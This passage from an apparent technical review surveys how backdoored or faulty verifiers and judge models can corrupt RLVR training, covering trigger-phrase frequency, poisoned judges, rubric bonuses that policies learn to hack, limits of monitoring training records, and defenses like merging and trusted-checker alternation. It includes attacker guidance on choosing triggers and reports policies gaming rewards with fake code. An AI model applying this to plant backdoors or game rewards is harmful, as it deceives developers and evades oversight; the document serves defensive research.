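| Frequency of the trigger | Expected appearances in training | Chance of at least one appearance in the 5,000 responses |
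|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 512 | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 51 | 39% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 0.5% |

A one-in-a-million phrase has about a 40 per cent chance of appearing during training, and a single appearance is unlikely to teach the policy to use it. A password-like string has no realistic chance of appearing. If it has five tokens and the policy would choose each with probability 1 in 10,000, its frequency is 1 in 10²⁰. A phrase that appears once in 1,000 responses could be rewarded hundreds of times, but it would almost certainly appear in the developer's sample too.

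The middle rows should worry a developer most. Training draws about 100 times as many responses as this audit does, so a phrase can be rare enough to escape the audit and still appear several times, or several dozen times, in training. Whether that is enough for the policy to learn the trigger depends on the learning rate, which questions the phrase appears with, and how readily the policy generalises from one question to another. Appearances in correct responses, or in groups where the verifier accepts every response anyway, don't reinforce wrong answers.

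Rad and colleagues' equation would overstate how quickly the model learns a rare trigger, because it assumes very large groups in which every possible response appears in proportion to its probability. On a question where the verifier accepts only the trigger, the equation gives the trigger an advantage of about one divided by the square root of its frequency, or 1,000 for a frequency of one in a million. In a real group of eight, the advantage can't exceed 2.65, and most groups don't contain the trigger.

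*From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) met the same difficulty in practice when it used GRPO to train backdoored models to name their own triggers. Early in training, the models almost never proposed a candidate that earned a useful reward, and training settled on poor guesses. The paper addressed this by storing the rare successes and reusing them. Standard GRPO doesn't store successes, so a trigger that appears once is used in only one update.

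Broader evidence also suggests that RLVR is better at strengthening existing behaviors than at finding new ones. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) counted the questions for which repeated sampling produced a verified solution before and after RLVR. More questions lost their verified solution than gained one. An attacker is therefore better off choosing a trigger phrase that the policy already writes occasionally.

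A trigger's frequency can also change for reasons unrelated to the reward it earns. A policy that learns to write tidier solutions may end more of them with "as required", which would trigger the backdoor more often. Egashira and colleagues use "conditional advantage" to measure whether a phrase tends to accompany correct work, and find that it helps predict whether a rare phrase spreads or fades.

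### Triggers in the question

An attacker who puts the trigger in the question doesn't have to guess what the policy will write. But if the trigger is a topic and the verifier accepts every response on it, all the advantages are zero. The policy may improve less on that topic because it misses that part of its training, but it doesn't learn any particular error.

A less thorough backdoor would still leave differences in reward within the group. If the verifier accepts every correct answer on the topic and 90 per cent of the wrong ones at random, J is 0.1 for those questions. Because the policy can't change the question, the theory of random errors applies well here, and it predicts slow learning in the right direction. If the verifier accepts 95 per cent of all answers regardless of correctness, J is zero and the updates are noise. They can still be large, because a single rejected response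 in a group of eight gets an advantage of −2.65.

A trigger in the question can teach a specific behaviour only if acceptance also depends on the response, for instance if the verifier accepts only answers that recommend a certain product. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports an attack through poisoned training prompts that relies on this dependence, rewarding harmful responses and penalising refusals. The attacker still faces the reachability problem, but on fewer questions.

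### When reward rises and correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, drop the assumption that verifier errors are random. They assume that the verifier stays fixed during training and accepts every correct answer, and that the policy continuously follows the exact gradient of the expected reward. A fixed verifier is realistic for a backdoor, because a laboratory that downloads a verifier would normally leave its weights unchanged during training.

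They divide responses into correct ones, wrong ones that the verifier accepts ("hacks"), and rejected ones. Let p now be the total probability of an accepted response and q the share of accepted responses that are hacks. The verifier's average reward is p, and the true rate of correct answers is p(1 − q). Moya and colleagues prove that reward rises while correctness falls during some part of training if and only if, at some moment,

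p · dq/dt > (1 − q) · dp/dt

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted responses shift towards hacks, and the right side is the correctness gained as the verifier accepts more responses overall. A growing share of hacks therefore does not necessarily make the policy worse, because the policy may also be solving more problems.

The simplest example has one response of each type, each with its own adjustable score. The hacked share then grows exactly when the hack is more probable than the correct answer. Suppose the policy gives the correct answer with probability 0.1, the hack (a wrong answer with the trigger) with probability 0.2, and a rejected answer otherwise. The formulas imply that the hacked share and correctness both rise. If the hack's probability is instead 0.8 and the rejected answer's is 0.1, reward rises but correctness falls.

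J is still positive in that second calculation, at about 0.11, because the verifier accepts all the correct answers and only 89 per cent of the wrong ones. A trigger can therefore do harm even when J is positive. Rad and colleagues' conclusion depends on every wrong response having the same chance of acceptance, but here the verifier always accepts the wrong response with the trigger and never accepts the one without it.

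The example suggests that a rare trigger should become less common where the policy often finds the correct answer, and more common where the policy almost never does. In a real network, however, a trigger that is less common than the correct answer may still spread, because responses share parameters. Moya and colleagues show that two effects, which they call hack bias and leakage, then determine whether the hacked share grows. Hack bias always favours hacks and is stronger when hacks are already common. Leakage arises when an update that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct responses. It can help or hinder the hacks.

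In simulations with a simple artificial policy, correctness fell from the start when hacks initially made up half of the accepted responses. When they started at 30 per cent, correctness rose at first and then fell. At 10 per cent, reward and correctness both improved. Hacks can therefore become dominant even when they start as a minority of accepted responses, and an early rise in correctness doesn't rule out a later decline.

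Moya and colleagues also tested a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on a task that required replacing a series of digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint that had those two right and the earlier ones wrong. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30 per cent correct responses, 30 per cent hacks and 40 per cent rejected responses. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4 per cent of the model's answers to test questions, but only 2.2 per cent were correct. The simple example predicts a tie when correct answers and hacks start out equally common, as they were in this mixture. Hacks may have prevailed because copying the hint is presumably much easier to learn than applying the rules.

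This clearly shows that reward and correctness can diverge, but the test conditions favored an attacker because the hack was common from the start and the prompt displayed it. A hidden phrase that appears once in 100,000 responses has neither advantage.

### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor can reliably tell a training run with hacks from one without them using the training record alone. The result holds even if the monitor sees every prompt, response and verdict, along with the policy's parameters and gradients, but it assumes the monitor has no other information about which answers are correct.

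The proof compares two worlds with the same verifier. In one, every accepted answer is correct, and in the other, some are wrong. Training in both worlds starts from the same policy and uses the same random choices, so the first sampled response is the same. The verifier then gives the same verdict, the algorithm makes the same update, and the next step again starts from identical policies. The records therefore match at every step, so the monitor must reach the same conclusion about both worlds, and that conclusion is wrong in one of them.

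Even if we know that some hacks exist, for any accepted answer there is a possible world in which the monitor mislabels that answer at least half the time. No automatic correction based on the same record can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers, because the record could stay the same if correct answers and hacks were swapped.

The theorem rules out only a guarantee that holds no matter which answers are actually correct, and any outside knowledge of correctness can break the argument. When a verifier compares answers with a reference, the reference provides that knowledge. If the stored answer is π/4 and the verifier accepts "π/3, as required", anyone who reads both can see the mistake. The theorem still rules out relying on the verdicts and the reward curve alone. A monitor might detect that "as required" is spreading, but a harmless habit, such as putting answers in boxes,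 would spread in the same way.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which predates RLVR, studies agents whose observed reward may differ from the true one. It proves that without some assumption about how the reward might be corrupted, no agent can be sure of doing well. In one example, a robot observes a high reward when it stands in the shower. That reward may be an error, in which case the robot should do something else, such as bake cakes. But the reward for baking cakes might equally be the error. The robot can't tell which reward is right from the observed rewards alone, so the designer has to supply an assumption or another source of information.

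### What the idealized models leave out

Moya and colleagues assume that the verifier never rejects a correct answer. Real verifiers do, which increases the benefit of using a trigger. If a verifier rejects 16.2 per cent of correct answers but accepts anything with the trigger, a policy that always answers correctly gets an average reward of 0.838, whereas one that always adds the trigger gets 1. Because the trigger raises the average reward even for correct answers, it could become well established in correct responses before the policy meets questions it can't solve.

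Rad and colleagues show that with the usual penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference model, training settles at a compromise between earning reward and staying close to that model. The penalty for using a trigger can be small. If the reference model writes a phrase with probability u, a policy that always writes it but otherwise behaves like the reference model incurs a penalty of β ln(1/u), where β is the penalty's weight. With β = 0.01, that is about 0.07 for a phrase that appears once in 1,000 responses and 0.14 for one that appears once in a million. On a question the policy can't solve, the phrase raises the reward from 0 to 1. This calculation leaves out GRPO's rescaling of the rewards, but it suggests that a light penalty would do little to stop a trigger once the policy had found it.

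The most important omission is probably how learning carries over between questions. Rad and colleagues' equation models a policy practising one question many times, but in their experiments the policy saw each question only twice. Egashira and colleagues showed the policy 32,000 questions once each. A habit can grow in such runs only if an update on one question changes the responses to others. A phrase such as "as required" can follow almost any answer, so it may carry over more easily than a method for solving one type of problem. Neither Rad and colleagues' model nor Moya and colleagues' predicts how much more easily.

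## Experiments that plant a flaw in a judge model

*BADJUDGE* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether fine-tuning can give a judge a reliable trigger without changing its other verdicts. The experiments used language models that grade the quality of written answers, and found that fine-tuning often can do this if the attacker controls enough of the judge's training data.

### A poisoned grader

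The attacker in this study controls both the judge and a candidate model it will grade, and wants the judge to overrate the candidate. Tong and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a small chat model, to write feedback on an answer and then score it from 1 to 5. In the main experiment, they poisoned 10 per cent of the judge's training examples. They also fine-tuned the candidate to put the trigger in every answer, and had it answer 80 open-ended questions.

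The researchers tried three kinds of trigger: a rare word ("cf"), a writing style and a type of sentence structure. They also varied the attacker's access. With minimal access, the attacker can publish text that the judge's developer may collect, but can't choose its label or control which text the developer uses. With partial access, the attacker can also set the labels, like the dishonest label supplier described earlier. With full access, the attacker can also choose which examples to poison, as the publisher of a verifier could.

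In the table, attack success is the share of the candidate's answers that got the top score. Clean accuracy is how often the judge's score for an answer without the trigger exactly matched the score from GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model. Clean accuracy was 42.5 per cent before the poisoning.

| Access | Trigger | Attack success before → after | Mean score before → after | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
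| Minimal | Rare word | 0% → 1.25% | 1.31 → 2.33 | 55.0% |
| Minimal | Style | 0% → 0% | 1.55 → 1.24 | 47.5% |
| Minimal | Structure | 0% → 0% | 1.39 → 1.34 | 51.2% |
| Partial | Rare word | 0% → 25.0% | 1.35 → 2.96 | 46.2% |
| Partial | Style | 13.8% → 85.0% | 2.38 → 4.62 | 23.8% |
| Partial | Structure | 0% → 10.0% | 1.38 → 1.70 | 43.8% |
| Full | Rare word | 0% → 93.8% | 1.51 → 4.90 | 45.0% |
| Full | Style | 5.0% → 62.5% | 1.77 → 4.00 | 33.8% |
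| Full | Structure | 5.0% → 87.5% | 1.77 → 4.71 | 25.0% |

Full access made the attack very effective with all three triggers. Minimal access had little effect. The rare word raised the mean score by about one point, but only one answer in 80 got the top mark. An answer verifier gives reward only when it accepts an answer, so an increase that small might not earn a policy any reward. Tong and colleagues conclude that the attack becomes more severe with more access. This is true of the rare word and the sentence structure, but the style trigger worked better with partial access than with full access.

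Far fewer poisoned examples could also be enough. With full access and the rare word, poisoning 1 per cent of the examples, or about 1,000, gave an attack success rate of 81.2 per cent according to the main text and 76.3 per cent according to the appendix. A dishonest label supplier may need more than 1,000 labels, because with partial access the rare word succeeded only 25 per cent of the time, even with ten times as many poisoned examples.

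It is harder to tell from these runs whether anyone would notice the poisoning. On 80 questions, a 2.5-point change in clean accuracy is two answers, and even the unpoisoned judge agreed with GPT-4o-mini less than half the time. But some drops were large, such as the 17.5 points with the full-access structure trigger, and a developer who tested an answer verifier on a standard benchmark would probably notice a drop of that size.

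A smaller experiment in the same paper is more relevant to answer verifiers because it tests a model that gives a two-way verdict. Tong and colleagues poisoned a guard model, which labels prompts as safe or unsafe. The attack success rate, here the share of unsafe prompts that the model labelled safe, rose from 45.0 to 82.9 per cent. The model's clean accuracy was 92.72 per cent before poisoning and 92.74 per cent after, so an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed the attack.

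The attack also worked when the rare trigger word was in the question (60.0 per cent success) or the scoring criteria (67.5 per cent) instead of the answer. It worked on judges built from two other model families too, Qwen (90.0 per cent) and Llama (78.8 per cent).

Results were more mixed for pairwise judges, which choose the better of two answers. With full access, the rare word raised the candidate's win rate against another model from 22.5 to 95.0 per cent, but clean accuracy fell from 78.8 to 53.8 per cent. The style and structure triggers lowered the candidate's win rate. *AutoBackdoor* (2025) gives another reason not to treat 94 per cent as typical. It describes a model fine-tuned to review scientific papers and to recommend a "strong accept" whenever a paper contained the trigger. With a sentence as the trigger and 10 per cent of the examples poisoned, the attack succeeded only 8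 per cent of the time.

### Averaging the backdoor away

Tong and colleagues found that model merging can defend against the backdoor with little computation. It averages the parameters of two models fine-tuned from the same starting weights. They merged the single-answer judge with the pairwise judge, even though they had poisoned both. On single answers, the success rate of the attack with full access and the rare word fell from 93.8 per cent to zero, and clean accuracy rose from 45.0 to 53.8 per cent. Drawing on earlier work, they argue that averaging dilutes the changes that produce the backdoor.

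On pairwise judging, merging only cut attack success from 95.0 to 58.8 per cent, so the "near 0%" in the paper's summary holds only for single answers. Further fine-tuning on clean data did nearly as well on single answers, reducing attack success to 6.3 per cent, but it requires data that the developer knows to be clean.

Nobody appears to have tried merging on a poisoned answer verifier. Merging requires a second verifier with the same architecture and starting weights. General-Verifier can't be averaged with CompassVerifier, for example, because every version of CompassVerifier is larger. Merging would also be unlikely to help if the backdoor were already in the starting weights, since both verifiers would inherit it.

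### What a grader can't tell us about a policy

The judges in these experiments score quality on a scale or choose between two answers, whereas an answer verifier decides whether two answers agree. The larger difference is that no policy learns from the judges' scores. Tong and colleagues directly taught the candidate to write the trigger, so no model had to find it by chance and be rewarded for it. An ordinary policy would probably almost never start an answer with a stray "cf", so a verifier backdoor that depended on it could go unused for a whole training run.

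Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did make a policy find the flaw for itself. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a judge model scores each response against a written list of criteria, so there is no single correct answer. Wang and colleagues gave a response the reward

reward = clean score + α · b

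The clean score comes from a judge with ordinary instructions. A second judge sets b to 1 if one chosen feature is present and to 0 otherwise. In the main runs, α was 0.5. Both judges were Qwen3.5-27B, and Wang and colleagues describe no fine-tuning of either. The flaw was therefore in the second judge's prompt and in the formula that added the bonus, not in any weights, and anyone who read the code would have seen it.

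This makes little difference to the policy, because it learns from the reward, not from how the judge arrived at it. These runs are therefore reasonable evidence about how a policy responds to a hidden preference, but they don't show how to hide one in a model.

### When the policy found the bonus

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two datasets, VerInstruct for instruction following and HealthBench for health questions. They offered a bonus for one of four features: particular words, a polite or blessing tone, praise of the response itself, or a fixed layout. This gave eight combinations of dataset and feature. The words were ordinary, such as "empower" on VerInstruct and a closing "feel free" on HealthBench.

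They defined the start of hacking as the step when the average bonus and the frequency of the feature among high-scoring responses had each passed a threshold. The bonus threshold implies that 16 to 24 per cent of all responses were already earning the bonus, so the policy must have come across the feature some time earlier.

The odds ratio in the table compares how common the feature was in good and bad responses during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good responses. The last column gives scores on a related benchmark, which is IFBench for VerInstruct and HealthBench itself for HealthBench.

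| Dataset | Feature earning the bonus | Step at which hacking began | Odds ratio | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Layout | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | Never | Not given | Not given |
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
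| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| HealthBench | Layout | Never | Not given | Not given |

The untrained model scored 31.7 on IFBench, and training without a bonus raised this to 33.3. All three hacked models scored below the untrained one. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, and training without a bonus raised this to 47.4. Only the self-praising model scored below the untrained one on this benchmark. The other two improved, but less than the model trained without a bonus.

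Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy missed the bonus in two of the eight runs because it rarely wrote those features on those datasets. A separate test supports this explanation for tone. Qwen3-4B wrote in the required tone 98.7 per cent of the time when asked to, so it was capable of earning the bonus on VerInstruct but didn't use the tone often enough for training to reinforce it. It produced the required layout only 66 per cent of the time when asked, and on VerInstruct the policy adopted the layout slowly even after hacking had begun.

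Within each dataset, hacking began earlier when the feature tended to accompany good work. This is likely because training reinforces such a feature along with the good work, even without the bonus. Wang and colleagues claim that the pattern persists with other bonus sizes, but their figures don't support this well. They repeated two of the runs with α at 0.3 and at 1.0. Both times, the layout feature on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than the word feature on HealthBench, yet hacking began much later (step 316 against 133 at α = 0.3, and step 262 against 70 at α = 1.0). Differences between the datasets might explain this. Six hacked runs in all are too few to treat the odds ratio as more than an interesting clue to when hacking begins.

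The bonus probably also speeds up hacking compared with a backdoored verdict, because it can raise the reward of a response that is already excellent. If eight responses have the same clean score and only one gets the bonus, GRPO gives that one an advantage of +2.65, whatever the size of the bonus. A trigger in an answer verifier adds no reward when all eight answers are correct, so a policy would have fewer chances to learn it.

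Wang and colleagues also gave the training logs to an auditing agent, a language model with tools for searching and analysing them. The agent didn't see the clean scores but flagged all six hacked runs. They evaluated it only on those six, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. Gupta and Joshi list this study among those that rest on a single training run per setting or a single pairing of policy and judge, and the step numbers could well change with a different model.

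### Does a reference answer make planting harder?

No experiment has compared how easily a backdoor takes hold with and without a reference answer, so what follows is argument.

A flaw may be harder to plant in an answer verifier because its task is narrower. There are many defensible reasons to give an essay five out of five, but few to accept π/3 when the reference is π/4, so fine-tuning has to teach the model an exception to a rule it otherwise follows closely. A good verifier also has a high benchmark score, so an unintended loss of accuracy would be easier to notice than in a judge that starts at 42.5 per cent. And some verifiers see only a short extracted answer. An answer two symbols long has little room for a writing style, so the attacker would have to use words or symbols as the trigger.

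On the other hand, a binary verdict is a simple target. The attacker only needs to turn "incorrect" into "correct", not raise a score from 1.5 to 4.9, and "accept if the answers match or the phrase is present" is a simple rule to learn. The guard model learned something similar with no loss of clean accuracy. A reference answer also didn't protect the judges in *BADJUDGE*, whose training examples included one alongside the question, the response and the scoring criteria. But that reference was a model answer to an open-ended question, so a response could differ from it completely and still deserve full marks.

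Requiring the verifier to give its reasoning before its verdict, as General-Verifier does, may not help much either. The judges that Tong and colleagues poisoned similarly wrote feedback before giving a score.

A reference answer probably makes a backdoor somewhat harder to plant cleanly, but not hard enough to be a reliable defense. It is more useful after a backdoor is planted, because a second checker can compare the accepted answer with the same reference and reject it.

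### Which direct experiments exist

No published experiment appears to have planted a backdoor in the weights of a model that checks answers against a reference, whether or not a policy was then trained on the model's verdicts. Gupta and Joshi's survey, which covers work up to September 2026, describes none, though they warn that their search may have missed studies described in other terms.

The nearest precedent for an attack that starts with poisoned weights and ends with a changed policy comes from reinforcement learning with human feedback. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes work by Shi and colleagues and by Rando and Tramèr on reward models that learn from human preferences. An attacker adds a small number of poisoned examples to the reward model's training data so that a trigger phrase distorts the reward, and the language model trained on those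 rewards then picks up the trigger's effect. These reward models have no reference answer to compare with, so the work does not show how much protection one would give.

*Backdoors in RLVR* describes an attack on training with verifiable answers, but the attack does not modify the verifier. Its poisoned prompts lead the policy to produce harmful text and then give the correct answer to a maths question, which a sound verifier accepts. Other researchers have added triggers to rule-based checkers, or trained policies against unmodified judges that can be fooled by stock phrases that introduce reasoning, but neither approach plants a flaw in a verifier's weights.

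The missing experiment needn't be expensive, so cost is unlikely to be the main reason that nobody has published it. Tong and colleagues trained each judge or candidate in about five hours on four workstation graphics cards, and Wang and colleagues used roughly 2,000 hours of H100 data-centre chip time for all their training runs. General-Verifier is also much smaller than the judges that scored answers in either study.

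## Experiments that write a trigger into the reward

Egashira and colleagues at ETH Zurich took a program that graded arithmetic correctly and added a rule that accepted any response containing a chosen word. Like the bonus that Wang and colleagues added to a judge's score, the rule was not hidden, so these runs show how a policy responds to a trigger but not how to hide one. They are closer to a backdoored answer verifier than Wang and colleagues' experiment is, because the program otherwise checked each response against a single correct answer.

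### One extra rule in a correct checker

The problems come from Reasoning Gym, a library that generates exercises. Each involves adding and subtracting three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 = 79.637. Because a program can grade these answers perfectly, Egashira and colleagues could record both the oracle reward and the altered checker's reward for every response. The library also generated new problems at every step, so the policy's scores never came from problems it had already practised.

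Egashira and colleagues trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, which had not been tuned to follow instructions. They used DAPO, one of the GRPO variants described earlier, for 500 steps, each with 64 problems and four responses per problem. They then gave every trained model 500 new problems and 16 attempts at each. In the table, pass@1 is the percentage of single attempts that were correct, and pass@16 is the percentage of problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts.

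| Checker used in training | Qwen3 pass@1 | Qwen3 pass@16 | OLMo3 pass@1 | OLMo3 pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 20.6 | 86.2 | 16.2 | 75.8 |
| Correct checker | 85.6 | 91.0 | 93.5 | 96.2 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 89.2 | 87.4 | 92.8 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 89.4 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2 | 87.4 | 54.3 | 70.4 |
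| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 90.0 | 54.3 | 82.6 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 21.2 |

Egashira and colleagues distinguish three ways a faulty checker can affect training. In a delay, the oracle reward lags behind that of a run with the correct checker but ends close to it. In a plateau, it rises and then levels off well below the correct run. In a collapse, it falls during training, usually to a very low value. They classify the effect of the random errors as a delay, as the theory of random errors predicts. However, OLMo3 finished 13.5 points behind the correct run when half its correct answers were rejected, which is a large gap for a delay.

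The "Certainly" rule caused a plateau. Qwen3's pass@16 was almost as high as after training with the correct checker, so the model could still solve nearly all the problems in 16 attempts, but it was much less dependable on a single attempt. Its improvement over the untrained model is also smaller than it looks, because untrained Qwen3 scored 53.3 per cent on single attempts at a lower sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices less random.

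The "python" rule caused both models' performance to collapse far below its starting level, and extra attempts recovered little of the loss. The checker's false-positive rate was very low at the start of training, so measuring it then would have given a developer little warning.

The rule that accepts near misses is a much looser version of the numeric tolerance that an attacker might hide in a symbolic checker. By about step 50, nearly all of the policy's wrong answers were close enough to pass. All four responses to a problem then usually received a reward of 1, so their advantages were zero and learning stopped. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer, fewer wrong answers could pass, yet training went worse, especially for OLMo3. They suggest that the one-sided rule trained the policy to give answers that were too high or too low.

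A much tighter tolerance also did harm. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, plateaued with a tolerance of 0.0001 and collapsed with every looser tolerance tested. Xin's audit found the same 0.0001 tolerance in a maths checker. A visible flaw in a checking program can therefore damage a training run as much as a hidden flaw in a verifier model, at least on problems where the policy can easily produce near misses.

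These outcomes recurred across three random seeds and with two other algorithms, apart from a slight late decline in one near-miss run. A 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 model, trained for 250 steps, showed the same pattern, so small model size alone doesn't explain the results. All the runs used decimal arithmetic, where a model that cannot run code has little to gain from writing it, so it is less clear how far the results extend to other tasks.

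### Why the policy learned to write code

Models trained with the "python" rule began to write Python-like code, which nothing executed, and then put an arbitrary number in the answer box. For the problem above, the example Egashira and colleagues print ends in −33.054 instead of 79.637. The models could in theory have kept their accuracy and collected the full reward by adding the word "python" to an otherwise normal solution. With the "Certainly" rule, the model opened with that word and then mostly reasoned correctly.

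This is probably because of how the algorithm assigns credit. A base model writes "python" when it is about to produce code and rarely in the middle of ordinary arithmetic, so nearly all the responses that earn the extra reward are code. Since the advantage applies to the whole response, the update makes the code more likely along with the word. "Certainly" usually comes before an ordinary worked solution, so rewarding it reinforces ordinary worked solutions instead.

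Once nearly every response contains "python", training also does little to move the policy back to careful arithmetic. The checker accepts all four responses to each problem, whether or not they are correct, so a response with careful arithmetic gets the same reward as the others and the advantages are zero.

The same word could affect another model differently. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) cites a study in which Qwen2.5's accuracy improved mainly because training moved it from code to ordinary language, which was not true of Qwen2.5-Math, a version specialised for mathematics. Rewarding "python" might therefore do less damage to a model that reasons well in code. *Mirage or Method?* also found that a Llama model almost never used code on logic puzzles, so the trigger might never appear.

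Egashira and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the backdoor had no effect and the training curve looked like that of a run with the correct checker. In another test, the checker accepted any response whose length fell within a set range. Policies produced responses in that range but had difficulty targeting it, and the false-positive rate stayed below 0.3 in most runs.

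### Conditional advantage

To predict which outcome a trigger would cause, Egashira and colleagues defined its conditional advantage. They computed each response's advantage A* from the oracle reward, so that the trigger played no part in the grading, and averaged it over the set S_t of responses containing the trigger t:

C(t) = (1/|S_t|) Σ A*(y), summed over the responses y in S_t

Suppose a model answers each of two problems four times and gets two answers right per problem. The correct responses have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If a phrase appears in one correct response and two wrong ones, its conditional advantage is (1 − 1 − 1)/3, or about −0.33. This negative value means that the phrase tends to appear in responses that are worse than the model's average, and a positive value would mean the opposite.

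Egashira and colleagues then tested three-token phrases on OLMo3-7B. They selected phrases that appeared in 5 to 15 per cent of 10,240 responses by the untrained model. For each of 30 phrases with a positive conditional advantage and about 30 with a negative one, they trained a separate model with a checker that accepted anything containing that phrase. The table gives four of the runs, which they chose as illustrations.

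| Trigger | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final oracle reward | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 | To use the phrase at each addition |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 | To repeat the instructions instead of answering |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 | To begin a normal solution with the phrase |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 | To solve the problem without the phrase |

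Common phrases that accompanied good work caused a plateau, and less common ones still spread and did the same. Common phrases that accompanied bad work caused a collapse, but less common ones became rarer and did no harm.

Egashira and colleagues' explanation of the last result, that the oracle reward did not reinforce these phrases, is incomplete. The policy was trained on the altered checker's reward, which was 1 for every response containing the phrase, so a response with "let me verify" never had a negative advantage. The phrase presumably faded because the policy was learning quickly from correct solutions that didn't use it, and those updates affected its other responses too. If so, the same phrase might survive on harder problems, where the policy has fewer correct solutions to learn from.

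Conditional advantage was also a less consistent guide for single tokens than for phrases, because one token can appear in several ways of answering. Even the "less common" phrases appeared in about one response in 20, so the runs don't show what happens to a phrase that appears once in 10,000 responses.

An attacker could use the measure as easily as a developer. Most published RLVR work starts from public Qwen models, so anyone can sample one, grade the answers with a correct checker and look for suitable phrases. To ruin a run, the attacker would choose a common phrase that tends to appear with wrong answers. A phrase that tends to appear with correct answers would do less damage but might go unnoticed, because a plateau at 0.68 could look like an ordinary disappointing result. "As required", which can follow almost any answer, would probably behave more like "Certainly" than "python".

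### Triggers that sometimes fail

A trigger learned by fine-tuning may not work every time, as a coded rule does, so Egashira and colleagues repeated some runs with a checker that responded to the trigger only part of the time. When "python" worked in 80 per cent of cases, training was slow but did not fully collapse. Qwen3 began to collapse, then started recovering after about step 100. When the trigger worked half the time, neither model exploited it, and training was only slightly slower than with the correct checker.

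Gupta and Joshi's survey attributes the result for the trigger that works half the time to a low conditional advantage. This can't be right under the definition above, because conditional advantage depends only on the oracle reward and is the same however often the trigger works. Comparing average rewards gives a simpler explanation. A policy that always writes useless code earns about 0.5 with that trigger, while one that solves 85 per cent of the problems honestly earns about 0.85. At 80 per cent reliability, the two rewards are nearly equal, which fits the slow and incomplete recovery.

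The result doesn't apply to every trigger. With "Certainly" and with near misses, lower reliability reduced the damage gradually. A policy can write "Certainly" and still solve the problem, so it can get both rewards.

These runs matter for backdoors in real verifiers because the poisoned judges described earlier varied widely in reliability. A learned trigger that works only about 60 per cent of the time might do little harm if it accompanies bad work. However, the coded trigger failed at random, whereas a learned one would probably fail more often in some contexts than in others. A policy could learn to use the trigger where it works, so the trigger might become more reliable during training.

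### How common the trigger has to be

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) gives a better idea of how rare a trigger can be and still spread. Lyu and colleagues trained policies against unmodified judge models that compare answers with a reference. They studied 14 patterns that, without any planted backdoor, some judges wrongly accept, including a lone "{" and the words "Thought process:". Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the policy to control how often it produced each pattern.

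They define a pattern's exposure as the average number of rewarded responses that it should earn in one training step at the start:

exposure = responses per step × frequency of the pattern × judge's acceptance rate

Each step had 256 responses. In 12 of the 36 main runs, the policy came to exploit at least one pattern, and the first one it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that pattern in six of the 12 runs, and frequency alone in two. Lyu and colleagues recorded the exposures before training, so they did not fit the measure to the results.

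In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold within 300 steps. For a planted trigger that always works, an exposure of 1.92 means the phrase appears in about one of every 130 responses. The threshold isn't universal, since in a few additional runs a pattern with a starting exposure as low as 0.89 took over after another had spread. But before fine-tuning, the policy produced all 14 patterns together only about once in 9,000 responses, and control runs without the patterns in the fine-tuning data showed no exploitation.

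This suggests that calculating how often a trigger would appear in training overstates the danger from very rare triggers. The patterns that Lyu and colleagues' policies exploited had earned between 234 and 804 rewards before exploitation took hold. In the earlier example of a run with 512,000 rollouts, a phrase that appears in one in 1,000 rollouts would reach that range, but one that appears in one in 10,000 would not. The reward counts come from one 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Egashira and colleagues used a rate five times higher, which could let a trigger spread after fewer rewards.

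Exploitation also depended on problem difficulty. In the main runs, it occurred only on problems that the policy had initially solved once or twice in eight attempts. On problems that it had solved five to seven times, patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread. The advantages calculated earlier for a group of eight predict this difference. Egashira and colleagues' models also initially solved only about one problem in five, so the conditions in their runs favoured the trigger.

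### Alternating with a trusted checker

A laboratory that can't run a fully trusted checker on every response may be able to use one some of the time. Egashira and colleagues tested this by switching from the altered checker to the correct one at regular intervals. For the triggers that caused a plateau, using the correct checker on one training step in every ten was mostly enough to turn the plateau into a delay. With the trigger "python", that schedule only slightly slowed the collapse, and preventing it took the correct checker on one step in every two.

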